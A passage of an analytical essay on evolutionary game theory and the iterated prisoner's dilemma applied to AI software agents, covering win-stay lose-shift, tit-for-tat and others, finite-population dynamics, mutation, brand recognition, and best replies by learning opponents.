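However, it depends on both players agreeing about what happened. If the seller's export fails and both sides know it, they agree on who owes whom a cooperative move. But if the buyer's test wrongly reports junk, the buyer retaliates against a seller who believes it has done nothing wrong. The seller retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating, averaging 2.5 a round, just as TFT players do. WSLS handles both kinds of mistake because one round of mutual defection brings both players back to cooperation.

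### The payoff condition for win-stay, lose-shift

Whether WSLS is stable depends on a single choice. After any round in which both players made the same move, a WSLS opponent is about to cooperate. Cooperating in the next two rounds earns R + δR. Defecting earns T, and the opponent then defects for one round, which brings P at best. After those two rounds the opponent is ready to cooperate again in either case. WSLS is therefore stable if

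T + δP < R + δR,

which in long matches becomes 2R > T + P.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides of the second inequality equal 6, so WSLS fails at any δ below 1. In an endless match without mistakes, WSLS and ALLD both average 3 against WSLS. With mistakes, ALLD does better, averaging 3 − 1.5ε, while WSLS averages 3 − 5ε because each mistake between two WSLS players leads to a round of mutual defection.

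With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, the condition holds (4 > 3) and WSLS does well. These payoffs come from a donation game in which a cooperator gives up c = 1 so that the other player gains b = 3. In any donation game, the condition becomes b > 2c. Imhof and colleagues calculated which of ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS would prevail in a population of 10,000 with rare mutations and rare mistakes. With c = 1, ALLD averaged 97.4% of the population over the long run at b = 1.5, and WSLS averaged 96.5% at b = 2.5. TFT never reached 2%, but it helped WSLS by displacing ALLD. ALLC could not drift in and undermine WSLS, because WSLS exploits it. After mistakenly defecting against ALLC, WSLS earns T and keeps defecting.

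Longer punishments make a version of WSLS stable at the standard payoffs too. The version described by Clemens (2013), in *n-Move Memory Evolutionarily Stable Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, remembers n rounds. After the two players' moves differ, it defects until both have defected n times in a row, and then cooperates again. An opponent who defects against it gets T once and at most P for the next n rounds, so in long matches it is stable if

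(n + 1)R > T + nP.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two rounds of punishment are enough, because three rounds of mutual cooperation yield 9, while one defection followed by two rounds of mutual defection yields 7. Boyd's condition then holds for any δ above about 0.62. A developer facing these payoffs can therefore use a stable cooperative rule, but the rule needs more memory than WSLS.

### Only three stable rules with a memory of one round

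*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* found only three memory-one ESSs when players make rare mistakes: WSLS, GRIM and ALLD. David Housman, who reviewed Clemens's draft, argued that one step in the proof is false. But Boyd's condition leads to the same three strategies by a short argument, at least for matches with δ below 1.

A memory-one opponent's next move depends only on the last round, so it is already settled when the player chooses. The opponent's move after that will depend only on the round about to be played, so the player's best move depends only on what the opponent is about to do. A strategy that is the best reply to itself must therefore have one fixed response when its copy is about to cooperate and one, possibly different, when its copy is about to defect.

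If it defects in both cases, it is ALLD. It cannot cooperate in both cases, because ALLC is not a best reply to itself. It also cannot always do the opposite of its copy, because two copies make the same move after mutual cooperation. The only other possibility is to match the copy's coming move. For that to be a best reply, cooperating must bring further cooperation and defecting must bring punishment. The strategy must therefore cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after the players' moves differ. It is WSLS if it cooperates after mutual defection and GRIM if it defects.

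Contrite TFT is missing from the list because a player's standing can depend on events before the last round.

The payoffs determine which of the three are stable. In endless matches, according to Clemens, ALLD is always stable, WSLS requires 2R > T + P, and GRIM requires R + 2S < 3P. GRIM's condition comes from comparing it with ALLC, which cooperates unconditionally. When ALLC meets GRIM, mutual cooperation resumes whenever GRIM cooperates by mistake and lasts until either player defects by mistake. ALLC spends about a third of the match in mutual cooperation and averages (R + 2S)/3, while two GRIM players average P. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both averages are 1, so GRIM, like WSLS, is on the boundary of its condition. When δ is between 1/2 and 1 and mistakes are very rare, a match seldom lasts long enough for GRIM to cooperate by mistake, so GRIM is stable. But two GRIM players stop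 cooperating after their first mistake, so at these payoffs no stable memory-one rule can sustain cooperation over a long match.

### Why mistakes can favour efficient strategies

Boyd's result permits both cooperation and defection. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin reached a stronger conclusion in 1990, which Maskin illustrates in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* (2009). In his example, the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Everyone in a population alternates between cooperating and defecting, in step with each other, and defects forever once anyone breaks the pattern. Each player averages 1, half of what full cooperation would bring. If nobody makes mistakes, no mutant can do better against this population.

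But a mistake eventually breaks the pattern. A mutant can then invade if it is identical to the resident except that it cooperates once after the break. If the other player cooperates in the same round, the mutant cooperates from then on; otherwise it defects forever. After a break, the mutant and the resident both average 0 against residents, but two mutants average almost 2, so the mutant spreads. A similar mutant can invade any strategy that earns less against itself than it could, because a mistake lets the mutant signal while giving up almost no payoff.

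For the prisoner's dilemma, Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a stable strategy must cooperate almost fully with a copy of itself, and that such strategies exist. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is one such strategy under Maskin's payoffs. Bernergård (2010) explains in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* that the 1990 version of the theorem covers only strategies of finite complexity, treats mistakes as vanishingly rare, and uses a weak form of stability that allows neutral mutants.

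It also uses only long-run averages, which is why it excludes ALLD when Boyd's result does not. A newcomer can cooperate with ALLD once, to test whether its opponent uses the same strategy, without lowering its long-run average. At any δ below 1, the points lost in that test reduce its score, so ALLD resists sufficiently rare newcomers. But the share of newcomers that ALLD can resist shrinks as matches get longer. Without mistakes and at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the share that TFT needs to displace ALLD falls from about 6% at δ = 0.9 to about 0.5% at δ = 0.99.

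Simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues show that being an ESS can give a strategy little protection. They allowed strategies to depend on players' standings, set the rate of mistakes at 0.1%, and started each new mutant at 0.11% of the population. In endless matches with T = 5.5 and the other payoffs unchanged, ALLD is an ESS, but TFT can displace it from a starting share of about 0.07%. All 100 runs that started with ALLD ended in cooperation, 79 of them with contrite TFT or similar strategies. With T = 3.5, nine of the 100 runs got stuck with strategies that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

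### When the players take turns

In many dealings between agents, one agent sees the other's move before choosing its own, so a model of simultaneous moves doesn't fit. In a negotiation, for example, one agent makes an offer and the other replies to it. A data buyer might inspect each file before deciding whether to pay in full.

Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, analysed a donation game in which the players strictly alternate. If nobody makes mistakes, the memory-one strategies that can sustain cooperation are the same as in the simultaneous game, but the results for the two games differ when players do make mistakes.

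WSLS shows why. When players alternate, each WSLS player cooperates if the last two moves, its opponent's and its own, were the same. After one mistaken defection, the moves that follow are

D, C, D, D, C, D, D, C, …

and the two players cooperate only a third of the time until another mistake interrupts them. TFT does worse, since each player copies the move just before its own and one mistake leads to continuous defection.

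Two copies of *Firm but fair*, also called Forgiver, can recover from a mistake and return to cooperation within a few moves. The rule is (1, 0, 1, 1) in the order p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD, so it retaliates when an opponent defects against its cooperation, but cooperates after mutual defection. Yet it is not a best reply to itself. Suppose both players have just defected and it is the seller's turn. The buyer will cooperate next whether the seller cooperates or not, so the seller saves c by defecting again. If the rule instead always defected after mutual defection, it still would not be a best reply to itself, because the seller would do better to cooperate and have the buyer respond in kind.

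The rule has to make the seller indifferent. Cooperating costs the seller c and raises the chance that the buyer cooperates next from p_DD to 1. When mistakes are very rare, the two effects balance if

b(1 − p_DD) = c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, p_DD must be 2/3. Park and colleagues give the exact condition for any rate of mistakes below ½(1 − c/b). The stable cooperative rules form a line between GTFT and a randomising version of firm but fair. At b = 3, c = 1 and a 2% rate of mistakes, GTFT forgives about 65% of defections. The randomising version of firm but fair never forgives a defection against its own cooperation, but cooperates about 65% of the time after mutual defection.

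All of these are Nash equilibrium strategies, but none is an ESS. Because the opponent is indifferent, ALLC, TFT and every other strategy that always answers cooperation with cooperation can enter the population as neutral mutants. Taking turns therefore brings back the drift that mistakes prevent in the simultaneous game. A longer memory does not obviously solve the problem. Park and colleagues studied deterministic strategies that remember two rounds. They found many cooperative ESSs when players move simultaneously, but when players alternate, only ALLD was stable over a wide range of conditions.

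Evolving populations cooperated more than this might suggest. In simulations with 100 players and no mistakes, the two versions of the game produced nearly the same amount of cooperation. With a 2% rate of mistakes, players cooperated less when they alternated, mostly at intermediate values of b. Their strategies were close to the predicted ones, with p_DC near 1 and p_DD near 2/3. A population can lose one cooperative strategy and soon evolve another, so how often players cooperate depends only partly on the stability of any one strategy.

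### When simpler rules win ties

TFT needs two internal states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, whereas ALLC and ALLD need only one each. If an extra state lowers a strategy's payoff at all, ALLC does better than TFT in a population where everyone cooperates and no one makes mistakes, because TFT never needs to punish anyone there.

*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) studies players who choose finite automata to play an infinitely repeated game. They prefer a higher average payoff and, if payoffs are equal, an automaton with fewer states. Volij proves that the only evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is then the one-state automaton that always defects.

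The proof again uses a twin that ignores its opponent's moves. Any automaton with at least two states has such a twin with the same number of states, which can enter as a neutral mutant. ALLD can enter next, because it has fewer states than the twin and earns at least as much against the twin as the twin earns against itself. ALLD itself has no such twin because it has only one state.

Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1992. Their stable automata may defect at first, but then always cooperate with their own copies. They used the same kind of automata as Volij, but compared strategies in a different order. Suppose a few TFT players enter a population of ALLD players, and matches are endless. Both strategies average P against ALLD. Binmore and Samuelson then compare payoffs against TFT, where TFT earns more, so ALLD is not stable. Volij favours the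 strategy with fewer states before considering payoffs against TFT. ALLD has fewer, so it survives.

Volij objects that Binmore and Samuelson's order lets a payoff gain in a few matches outweigh a saving in complexity in all of them. His own order, however, lets an arbitrarily small saving in complexity outweigh a large gain from cooperation among mutants. Which order is the better approximation depends on the cost of each state and the number of mutants.

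Van Veelen and García replaced both orderings with a fixed cost k per state. At any positive k, ALLD is evolutionarily stable, and any other neutrally stable strategy must open with a defection. Because of that opening, two copies of the strategy use the punishment state at least once, so a mutant can't simply delete it.

But a small enough cost has little effect on cooperation. In their simulations of endless matches, with T = 4 and the other payoffs at 3, 1 and 0, cooperation nearly disappeared at a cost of k = 0.1 but rose towards its cost-free level as k approached zero. When k is small, STFT does only slightly worse than ALLD in a population of defectors, so chance can still make it common. Chance plays a smaller role in larger populations, which shifts the balance back towards ALLD at a given k.

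### Which assumptions fit software agents

Complexity costs give players a reason to drop the punishment state, but mistakes counter this by bringing that state into use. WSLS also needs only two states. In a very long match with occasional mistakes and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, two WSLS players average almost 2 per round. The only simpler automata, ALLD and ALLC, average about 1.5 and 0.5 against WSLS, so the second state would have to cost about half a point per round before either player could gain by dropping it. Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, found that when players sometimes misperceive moves and can use only two states, WSLS is essentially the only equilibrium that leads to cooperation.

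No theorem establishes which model describes deployed agents, but software agents do make mistakes. Requests time out, files arrive damaged, and a language model may misread a message or choose an unintended action. Remembering whether the other side cheated in the last round also takes very little computation compared with running the language model. For a rule as short as TFT or WSLS, the models with mistakes and small complexity costs therefore seem closer to reality than Volij's, in which any reduction in complexity, however small, decides between strategies with equal payoffs. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly mistakes affect populations of language-model agents.

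Complexity may matter more in other ways. An agent usually has to handle many kinds of interaction, and *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* examines a trade-off between the cost of complexity within one game and across several. Developers may also delete code they never see running, even if keeping it adds no complexity cost. If so, agents that cannot retaliate will appear more often than they would through random mutation.

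The best rule also depends on the kind of mistake. Contrite TFT suits a market where buyer and seller share a reliable record of every delivery and payment, so they agree about who defected. Without such a record, WSLS with a long enough punishment is safer. If the buyer always moves after seeing the seller's move, neither rule has the same guarantee, and the best available memory-one rules are the randomising ones whose populations ALLC can enter by drift.

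## How population size, mutation and matching change the answer

While everyone in the data market cooperates, selection does not remove ALLC. How often ALLC replaces a rule that retaliates depends on the number of agents, how often new strategies appear and who trades with whom. Studying these effects requires a different model from the replicator equation, which describes a very large population in which no new strategies arise.

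### The Moran process and the 1/N standard

The usual choice is the Moran process, which comes from population genetics. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, applied it to games. The population always has N members and changes one member at a time:

1. Every member plays every other member and receives an average payoff.
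2. Each payoff becomes a fitness of 1 − s + s × payoff, where s is the strength of selection. At s = 0, payoffs make no difference.
3. One member reproduces, and fitter members are proportionally more likely to be the one.
4. The copy replaces a randomly chosen member.
5. The process repeats until everyone uses the same strategy.

Suppose one mutant enters a population of residents. When there are i mutants, let fᵢ be a mutant's fitness and gᵢ a resident's. The chance that the mutant's descendants take over is

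ρ = 1/(1 + Q₁ + Q₂ + … ), with one term Qₖ for each k from 1 to N − 1,

where Qₖ = (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂)…(gₖ/fₖ). If the mutant is neutral, every fraction equals 1 and ρ = 1/N. This also follows without the formula, because one of the N members will eventually be the ancestor of the whole population, and each is equally likely to be that member.

In a finite population of size N, selection favours a mutant if its chance of taking over is above 1/N and opposes it if the chance is below 1/N. Nowak and colleagues call a resident strategy evolutionarily stable in such a population if a single mutant of any kind has both lower fitness than the residents and a chance of taking over below 1/N.

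Neutral strategies replace one another at the same average rate in populations of any size. In a population of N, if each new member mutates with probability u, N births produce Nu mutants on average. Each mutant has a 1/N chance of taking over the population, so an average of u successful mutants appear per N births. Each takeover takes longer in a larger population, however.

### One reciprocator among defectors

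With δ = 0.9 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, TFT must make up about 6% of a very large population to gain on ALLD. A single TFT player is below that share and earns less than the defectors around it. In a small population, however, a few lucky births can raise its descendants' share above the threshold.

Nowak and colleagues showed that when selection is weak and the population is large, a single mutant has a better than 1/N chance of taking over if it would earn more than the resident in a population that is one-third mutants. This is called the *one-third law*. In a population that is one-third TFT and two-thirds ALLD, TFT players would average 16 points per match and ALLD players 11.3, so TFT easily meets this condition.

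In smaller populations matches must last longer. At these payoffs, TFT has better than neutral odds against ALLD if matches average more than

- 10.5 rounds in a population of three,
- 6.75 rounds in a population of four, or
- 3 rounds in a large population.

At δ = 0.9, matches average ten rounds, so a population of four is enough for TFT to have better than neutral odds against ALLD. By the same formula, ALLD has better than neutral odds against TFT only in a population of two. ALLD is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) against TFT in the classical sense, but it fails the finite-population test.

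This advantage depends on weak selection. If s stays fixed while N grows, TFT's chance of taking over eventually falls below 1/N. TFT earns less than its rival until about six players use it in a population of 100, or about 600 in a population of 10,000, and it rarely reaches 600 by chance. Reciprocity therefore starts most easily in populations of intermediate size.

### Cycles among three strategies, and when win-stay, lose-shift prevails

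Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations of ALLD, TFT and ALLC players. The populations cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, and the time average could be concentrated entirely on TFT. This differs from the mostly defecting population one might expect, given that ALLD is the only one of the three strategies that earns strictly more against itself than the others earn against it.

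Imhof and colleagues later found, when comparing TFT with WSLS, that mistakes reverse that result. Large populations spent nearly all their time at TFT when the only strategies were ALLD and TFT, but nearly all of it at ALLD once ALLC was added. Errors let ALLC earn more than TFT among TFT players, so a single ALLC mutant has a real chance of taking over however large the population is. But the chance that a mutant displaces ALLD shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

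In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) give an example with 100 players. A single TFT player takes over a population of ALLD players with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected for a neutral mutant, yet the population still plays ALLD 61.9% of the time. They attribute this to TFT needing two players before it gains an advantage over ALLD, whereas a single ALLC player already has an advantage among TFT players, as does a single ALLD player among ALLC players.

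WSLS can break the cycle because it exploits ALLC after a mistake. How large the benefit of cooperation must be depends on which other strategies are available. In an endless donation game with cost c and benefit b, two WSLS players average b − c. Against ALLD, WSLS cooperates every other round and averages −c/2, while ALLD averages b/2. When selection is weak and only these two compete, WSLS prevails if it would earn more in an evenly mixed population:

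(b − c) − c/2 > b/2 + 0, or b > 3c.

Under strong selection the threshold rises to about 3.6c. But Imhof and colleagues show that if TFT is also available, b > 2c is enough at any strength of selection, because TFT displaces ALLD first.

Adding a fifth strategy, GTFT, changes the results when the benefit of cooperation is low. With c = 1 and b = 2, a version of GTFT that forgives one defection in ten made up 67% of the population over the long run, and ALLD made up 30%. At b = 2.5, WSLS made up 94%. When GTFT forgave half of all defections instead, its share at b = 2 was only 6%, and ALLD's was 89%.

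WSLS is also less dominant when it competes with more strategies. Baek and colleagues allowed all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and found that WSLS was the most common when the cost of cooperation was low, but its share was only 26%. When the cost exceeded half the benefit, ALLD led with 26.6% and WSLS fell to 7.8%.

### How often new strategies appear

These calculations all assume that mutations are so rare that each mutant's line takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) point out in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that experiments with people suggest much higher rates. They simulated populations in which, at each step, each player either adopts a random strategy, with probability u, or compares its payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy.

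The clearest case has 100 players, a cost of cooperating equal to 70% of the benefit, and three strategies: always defect (ALLD), always cooperate (ALLC) and a generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) that forgives one defection in ten. Earlier models had produced little cooperation at that cost-to-benefit ratio.

| Mutation probability u | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 100% | each strategy has about a third of the population; players cooperate 57% of the time |
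| 2.5% to 6.3% | most players use GTFT; players cooperate about 90% of the time |
| 0.4% or less | virtually everyone plays ALLD virtually all the time |

As u falls from 100%, cooperation first drops and then climbs steeply. It drops because many of the randomly chosen strategies are easy to exploit, so selection favours ALLD. It climbs as selection becomes strong enough to remove the exploitable strategies.

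Moderate mutation helps for two reasons. In a population of defectors, it keeps supplying GTFT players, so eventually enough are present at once to gain on ALLD. In a population of GTFT players, it keeps supplying defectors, and while they are present GTFT earns strictly more than ALLC, so ALLC can no longer spread by drift. Tkadlec and colleagues checked the role of ALLC by replacing it with a second copy of ALLD. Cooperation was then high at every sufficiently low mutation rate, even though two of the three strategies were defectors, so ALLC mutants were worse for resident GTFT players than ALLD mutants.

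The result also held in larger strategy sets. With 100 players, the best mutation rates were between 1% and 3% for strategies that react only to the opponent's last move, and between 3% and 5% for memory-one strategies.

This is consistent with Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem, which only requires that *some* mixture of mutants undermines each resident. Tkadlec and colleagues drew mutants at random, and these favoured cooperation on average.

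### Which new strategies appear

The theorems on indirect invasion show that every equilibrium has a path out, but not how long a population takes to find it, which depends on which mutants tend to arise. García and Traulsen (2012) show how much the mix of mutants matters, even when mutations are rare, in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*.

With two strategies, A is more common than B in the long run if

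(chance that B mutates into A) × (chance that A takes over from B)

exceeds the same product with A and B exchanged. A strong enough bias in mutation can therefore outweigh any payoff disadvantage, though the bias it takes grows very quickly with population size. A ratio of mutation rates that just offsets a disadvantage among 100 players must be roughly squared to offset it among 200.

When two strategies earn the same payoff, mutation rates alone determine how much time the population spends at each. If TFT and ALLC were the only strategies, and mutations that remove retaliation were three times as common as mutations that add it, the population would spend three-quarters of its time at ALLC.

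García and Traulsen then compared two kinds of mutation among eight strategies. Each strategy is a string of three choices: the first move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection. With 0 for cooperate and 1 for defect, ALLC is 000, TFT is 001 and ALLD is 111. When a mutation can turn any strategy into any other with equal probability, TFT is the most common strategy unless selection is very strong. When a mutation changes only one digit, ALLD overtakes TFT at a much lower strength of selection, and populations cooperate much less.

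The codes suggest why. TFT is one change away from ALLC, which undermines it, but ALLD is two changes away from TFT, so weakening a cooperative market takes fewer changes than rescuing a defecting one. A population of defectors must first pass through another strategy, such as suspicious tit for tat (101).

Even the choice of strategies to include can bias the result. García and Traulsen observe that two of the three strategies in the ALLC, TFT and ALLD model cooperate fully with themselves, so the population would still cooperate two-thirds of the time if payoffs had no effect on which strategies spread.

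### Meeting one's own kind

The models above pair players at random. Matching like with like more often than chance would is called *assortment*. Suppose a player is matched with someone using the same strategy with probability r, and otherwise with a random member of the population. At δ = 0.9, a rare TFT player among defectors then averages 3r + 0.9(1 − r), while the defectors average 1. TFT earns more than the defectors if r exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

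In a single-round game, a rare cooperator averages 3r among defectors, so r must exceed 1/3 for it to outperform them. Repetition reduces what a reciprocator loses to each defector, so it can succeed while meeting its own kind far less often.

A little assortment helps mainly by making it easier for a population to move away from defection, and does less to protect a population that already cooperates. If TFT players drift to ALLC under random matching, a rare ALLD player begins to gain once ALLC's share passes 44%. This threshold rises to 47% at r = 5% and 51% at r = 10%. ALLD can profit in a population made up entirely of ALLC unless r exceeds one half.

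This fits the simulations in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, which oscillated endlessly with repetition alone. When van Veelen and colleagues combined many repetitions with a small amount of population structure, average cooperation was high. García said that human cooperation takes a bit of structure and a lot of repetition.

### Agents that keep their rule whatever it earns

In every model above, an unprofitable strategy dies out, but a developer could keep an agent's rule regardless of its results. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) studies how such agents affect everyone else.

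In the model, individuals occupy the nodes of a network and interact only with their neighbours. Each individual either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects on all of them, and occasionally copies a neighbour, usually a successful one. Some randomly chosen nodes instead hold artificial agents, which never change their behaviour and are never copied. TFT-like agents give cooperating neighbours a payoff of R and defecting neighbours a payoff of P. Neutral agents give every neighbour zero.

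In the main example there are 800 nodes with four neighbours each, and cooperation brings 3.5 times what it costs. Without agents, that is slightly too little for cooperation to prevail. The formulas of Fu and colleagues give these approximate results, where cooperation is measured among ordinary individuals only:

| | TFT-like agents | Neutral agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share needed to raise cooperation above one half | 5% | 17% |
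| Cooperation without agents | 42% | 42% |
| Cooperation at the best share of agents | 78% | 56% |

Cooperation peaked when agents held between 40% and 50% of the nodes and fell beyond that. Neutral agents help at first because they separate cooperators from defectors and leave each individual with fewer ordinary neighbours. TFT-like agents also make cooperation advantageous. But cooperation spreads when individuals copy cooperating neighbours, and too many agents break up the clusters in which this happens. Agents run by language models, with policies ranging from generous to harsh, produced a similar threshold and optimum in the team's simulations.

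These results have an important limit as a guide to choosing a bargaining rule. The experimenters set the number of agents, so the rule can't be displaced however badly it does. The ordinary individuals also have no memory of past rounds and can't reciprocate, and payoffs affect copying only weakly. In the model, a fixed rule can change the behaviour of the population around it if somebody is willing to bear its losses.

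### From populations to AI developers

Most of these models were built for genes or for people who imitate one another, so applying them to agents from competing developers is inference. The nearest counterparts are probably these:

| In the models | Among deployed agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| copying a successful member | users switch to another supplier's agent | users also care about price, speed and other tasks |
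| mutation | a new release, fine-tuning or a changed prompt | developers search for changes that pay |
| N independent members | a few suppliers, each with many identical copies | one decision changes thousands of agents |
| random pairs | trade within sectors and on platforms | an agent may recognise the other's supplier |

A company probably chooses an agent for many reasons besides how well it handles repeated dealings. If so, selection on the agent's bargaining rule is weak. A rule that slightly lowers its users' payoffs can then survive for a long time, but random drift also has more influence on which rules spread.

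Users who switch to a named product get its exact rule, but a rival developer who imitates it from outside sees only its moves. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled players who must infer a strategy from a limited number of observed moves. They argue that this uncertainty can help a population escape from full defection to WSLS if players give up little by cooperating. The uncertainty may do harm in a market where products already cooperate, because TFT and ALLC make identical moves there and an imitator could copy TFT's cooperation without its retaliation.

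**Releases and prompts.** Frequent updates and customised prompts should keep a market more varied than the rare-mutation models assume. According to Tkadlec and colleagues' results, that variety would favour cooperation. Other users can't copy a prompt they never see, but this may not matter, because their further simulations suggest that variation helps even when players cannot pass it on.

Whether the variety includes defectors matters more. At δ = 0.9, TFT earns 0.9 points a round more than ALLC against each defector it meets. If 2% of agents always defect, TFT's overall advantage is only 0.018 points a round, and if every developer trains its agents never to cheat, the advantage is zero. Retaliation would then be most easily lost in a market where every agent is honest. Honest mistakes would not help TFT, though they can protect WSLS at suitable payoffs.

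Mutation in the models is random, whereas a developer can test thousands of variants and release the one that earns most. Such testing gains nothing against a market that uses only TFT at δ = 0.9, because no variant earns more there than TFT. It matters once some agents have stopped retaliating. Random mutation might not produce ALLD until ALLC has passed 89% of the population, when ALLD can take over completely, but a developer looking for easy targets could find them soon after ALLC passes 44%. Rare defectors would then spread for a while, drive down ALLC and die out, leaving TFT with a larger share of the population than before.

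Actively searching for victims could therefore make crises more frequent but smaller. It would also shorten other paths, including those out of defection, and no theorem establishes which effect is larger.

**Mass switching.** A market with 10,000 buyers but only four suppliers has far fewer than 10,000 independent decisions. Chance therefore matters more, and the market can suddenly cross thresholds. In a market of defectors, a supplier with a 10% share that switches all its agents to TFT immediately passes the 6% that TFT needs. In a market of TFT agents, if a supplier with a 45% share drops retaliation, ALLC rises from zero to just above the share at which ALLD begins to gain.

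A large supplier must also consider how its copies treat one another. Suppose everyone uses ALLC and a supplier with 60% of the market switches all its agents to ALLD. They used to average 3 points a round, and now they average

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6.

A supplier that compares its agents' earnings before and after the update would reverse it. But the remaining ALLC agents now average only 1.2, so users who compare products would move towards the defecting supplier. Concentration protects cooperation only if suppliers respond to total earnings rather than to their lead over competitors.

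**Recognisable brands.** If agents can identify each other's brand, cooperation can start with even a tiny share of a market of defectors. Agents of one brand earn 3 points a round by cooperating with each other and 1 by defecting against everyone else, so they earn more than the defectors around them.

The same ability threatens a market of TFT agents. If agents of one brand cooperate with each other and always defect against outsiders, they average 3 against each other and 1.4 against TFT agents, which average 0.9 in return. The brand earns more than TFT once it holds about 43% of the market, whereas ALLD would need more than 94%. The advantage lasts only while competitors cannot fake the brand, as with the tags that Adami and Hintze gave their simulated players.

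## Opponents that learn, or that can read the strategy

In the population models above, each agent keeps one strategy for the whole match. A seller might instead use a learning agent that adjusts to the buyer's behaviour, or the agent's developer might read the buyer's code and write a program to counter it. A fixed rule cannot change in response, so its safety depends on how much such an opponent could gain by exploiting it.

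### The best reply to a known rule

Once the seller knows the buyer's rule, it faces an ordinary optimisation problem. If the rule depends only on the outcomes of the last k rounds, the seller can use those outcomes to predict the buyer's next move. For each move of its own, the seller then knows the expected payoff and the probability of each possible new history. This is a Markov decision process, which standard software can solve.

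*Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Wang and Lin, 2019) proves that any rule which could make either move after every history has a deterministic best reply. If the rule is memory-one, an opponent can find that reply by comparing only 15 deterministic strategies. If the rule ignores history, as a coin toss does, the best reply is to always defect (ALLD).

The next table shows best replies to four rules in a very long match with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

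| Known rule | Best reply | The reply averages | The rule averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | always defect | 5 | 0 |
| TFT | always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| GRIM | always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Noisy tit for two tats | alternate | 3.65 | 1.65 |

The last rule is too forgiving. It cooperates with probability 0.1 after two defections in a row and with probability 0.9 otherwise. Wang and Lin found that the best reply is to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which never triggers the punishment. The alternating player earns 2.7 when cooperating and 4.6 when defecting, or 3.65 on average. Wang and Lin report an average of 2.67, which is less than the 2.7 a player would earn by always cooperating.

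TFT and GRIM have the same best reply, but a learner that does not know the rule has to try defecting to find out what happens. Against TFT, a learner that defects once and then cooperates earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, a loss of 1 point. Against GRIM, after a single defection the learner and the buyer each lose 2 points in almost every later round. A rule used against learners should therefore stop punishing them once they cooperate again.

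A seller that maximises its own long-run payoff, however skilled, can do no better than cooperate with a partner strategy. But an agent trained to maximise only its next payoff will defect against any rule.

An agent that faces several different fixed strategies has a harder problem. Wang and Lin give an example with ten opponents, where cooperating is the best reply to nine and defecting is the best reply to the other. If the agent must use the same memory-one strategy against all ten, its best deterministic choice is tit-for-tat, with an average payoff of 1.90. A randomised strategy averages 2.02. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) gives a compact method for finding the best memory-one reply to any known set of memory-one opponents. An agent with a longer memory could do better by working out during the match which strategy it faces.

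### Whether adapting is safer

If fixed rules are easy to study, the buyer's developer might prefer an agent that adapts. Some learning algorithms, called no-regret algorithms, guarantee that a player's average *regret* per round shrinks toward zero as the match gets longer. Regret is how much more the player could have earned by acting differently against the same opponent moves. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) distinguishes external regret from swap regret. External regret compares the player's earnings with those from the best single action in hindsight. Swap regret compares them with the earnings from every consistent substitution, such as defecting in all the rounds where the player had cooperated.

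An opponent who varies its play over time can exploit an ordinary no-regret learner in some games, according to *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024). *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent can average no more than the Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. This value is the most the opponent could get by committing to a fixed mixture of actions and letting the learner reply. If the learner has only two actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary guarantee of no external regret is enough. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that some richer games require stronger conditions.

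In the prisoner's dilemma, however, this protection requires defecting in almost every round. Whatever the opponent does in a round, defecting earns the learner at least 1 point more than cooperating. Each round of cooperation therefore adds at least 1 point of regret, so a no-regret learner must defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Its opponent's Stackelberg value is 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so it leaves out the main reason to cooperate, which is that the opponent will respond.

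Learners that do take the opponent's responses into account can cooperate, but they can also be exploited. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed both in matches of 100 rounds with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The agents were small neural networks that received the whole history of the match. Such a network can adapt to an opponent during a match without changing its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

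The team first trained an agent against random memory-one strategies without telling it which one it faced. The agent learned to identify each opponent by how it played and to settle on the best reply. The team then froze the agent's weights. This made it a fixed strategy, although a complicated one, because it still chose its moves based on the history of play but by a rule that no longer changed.

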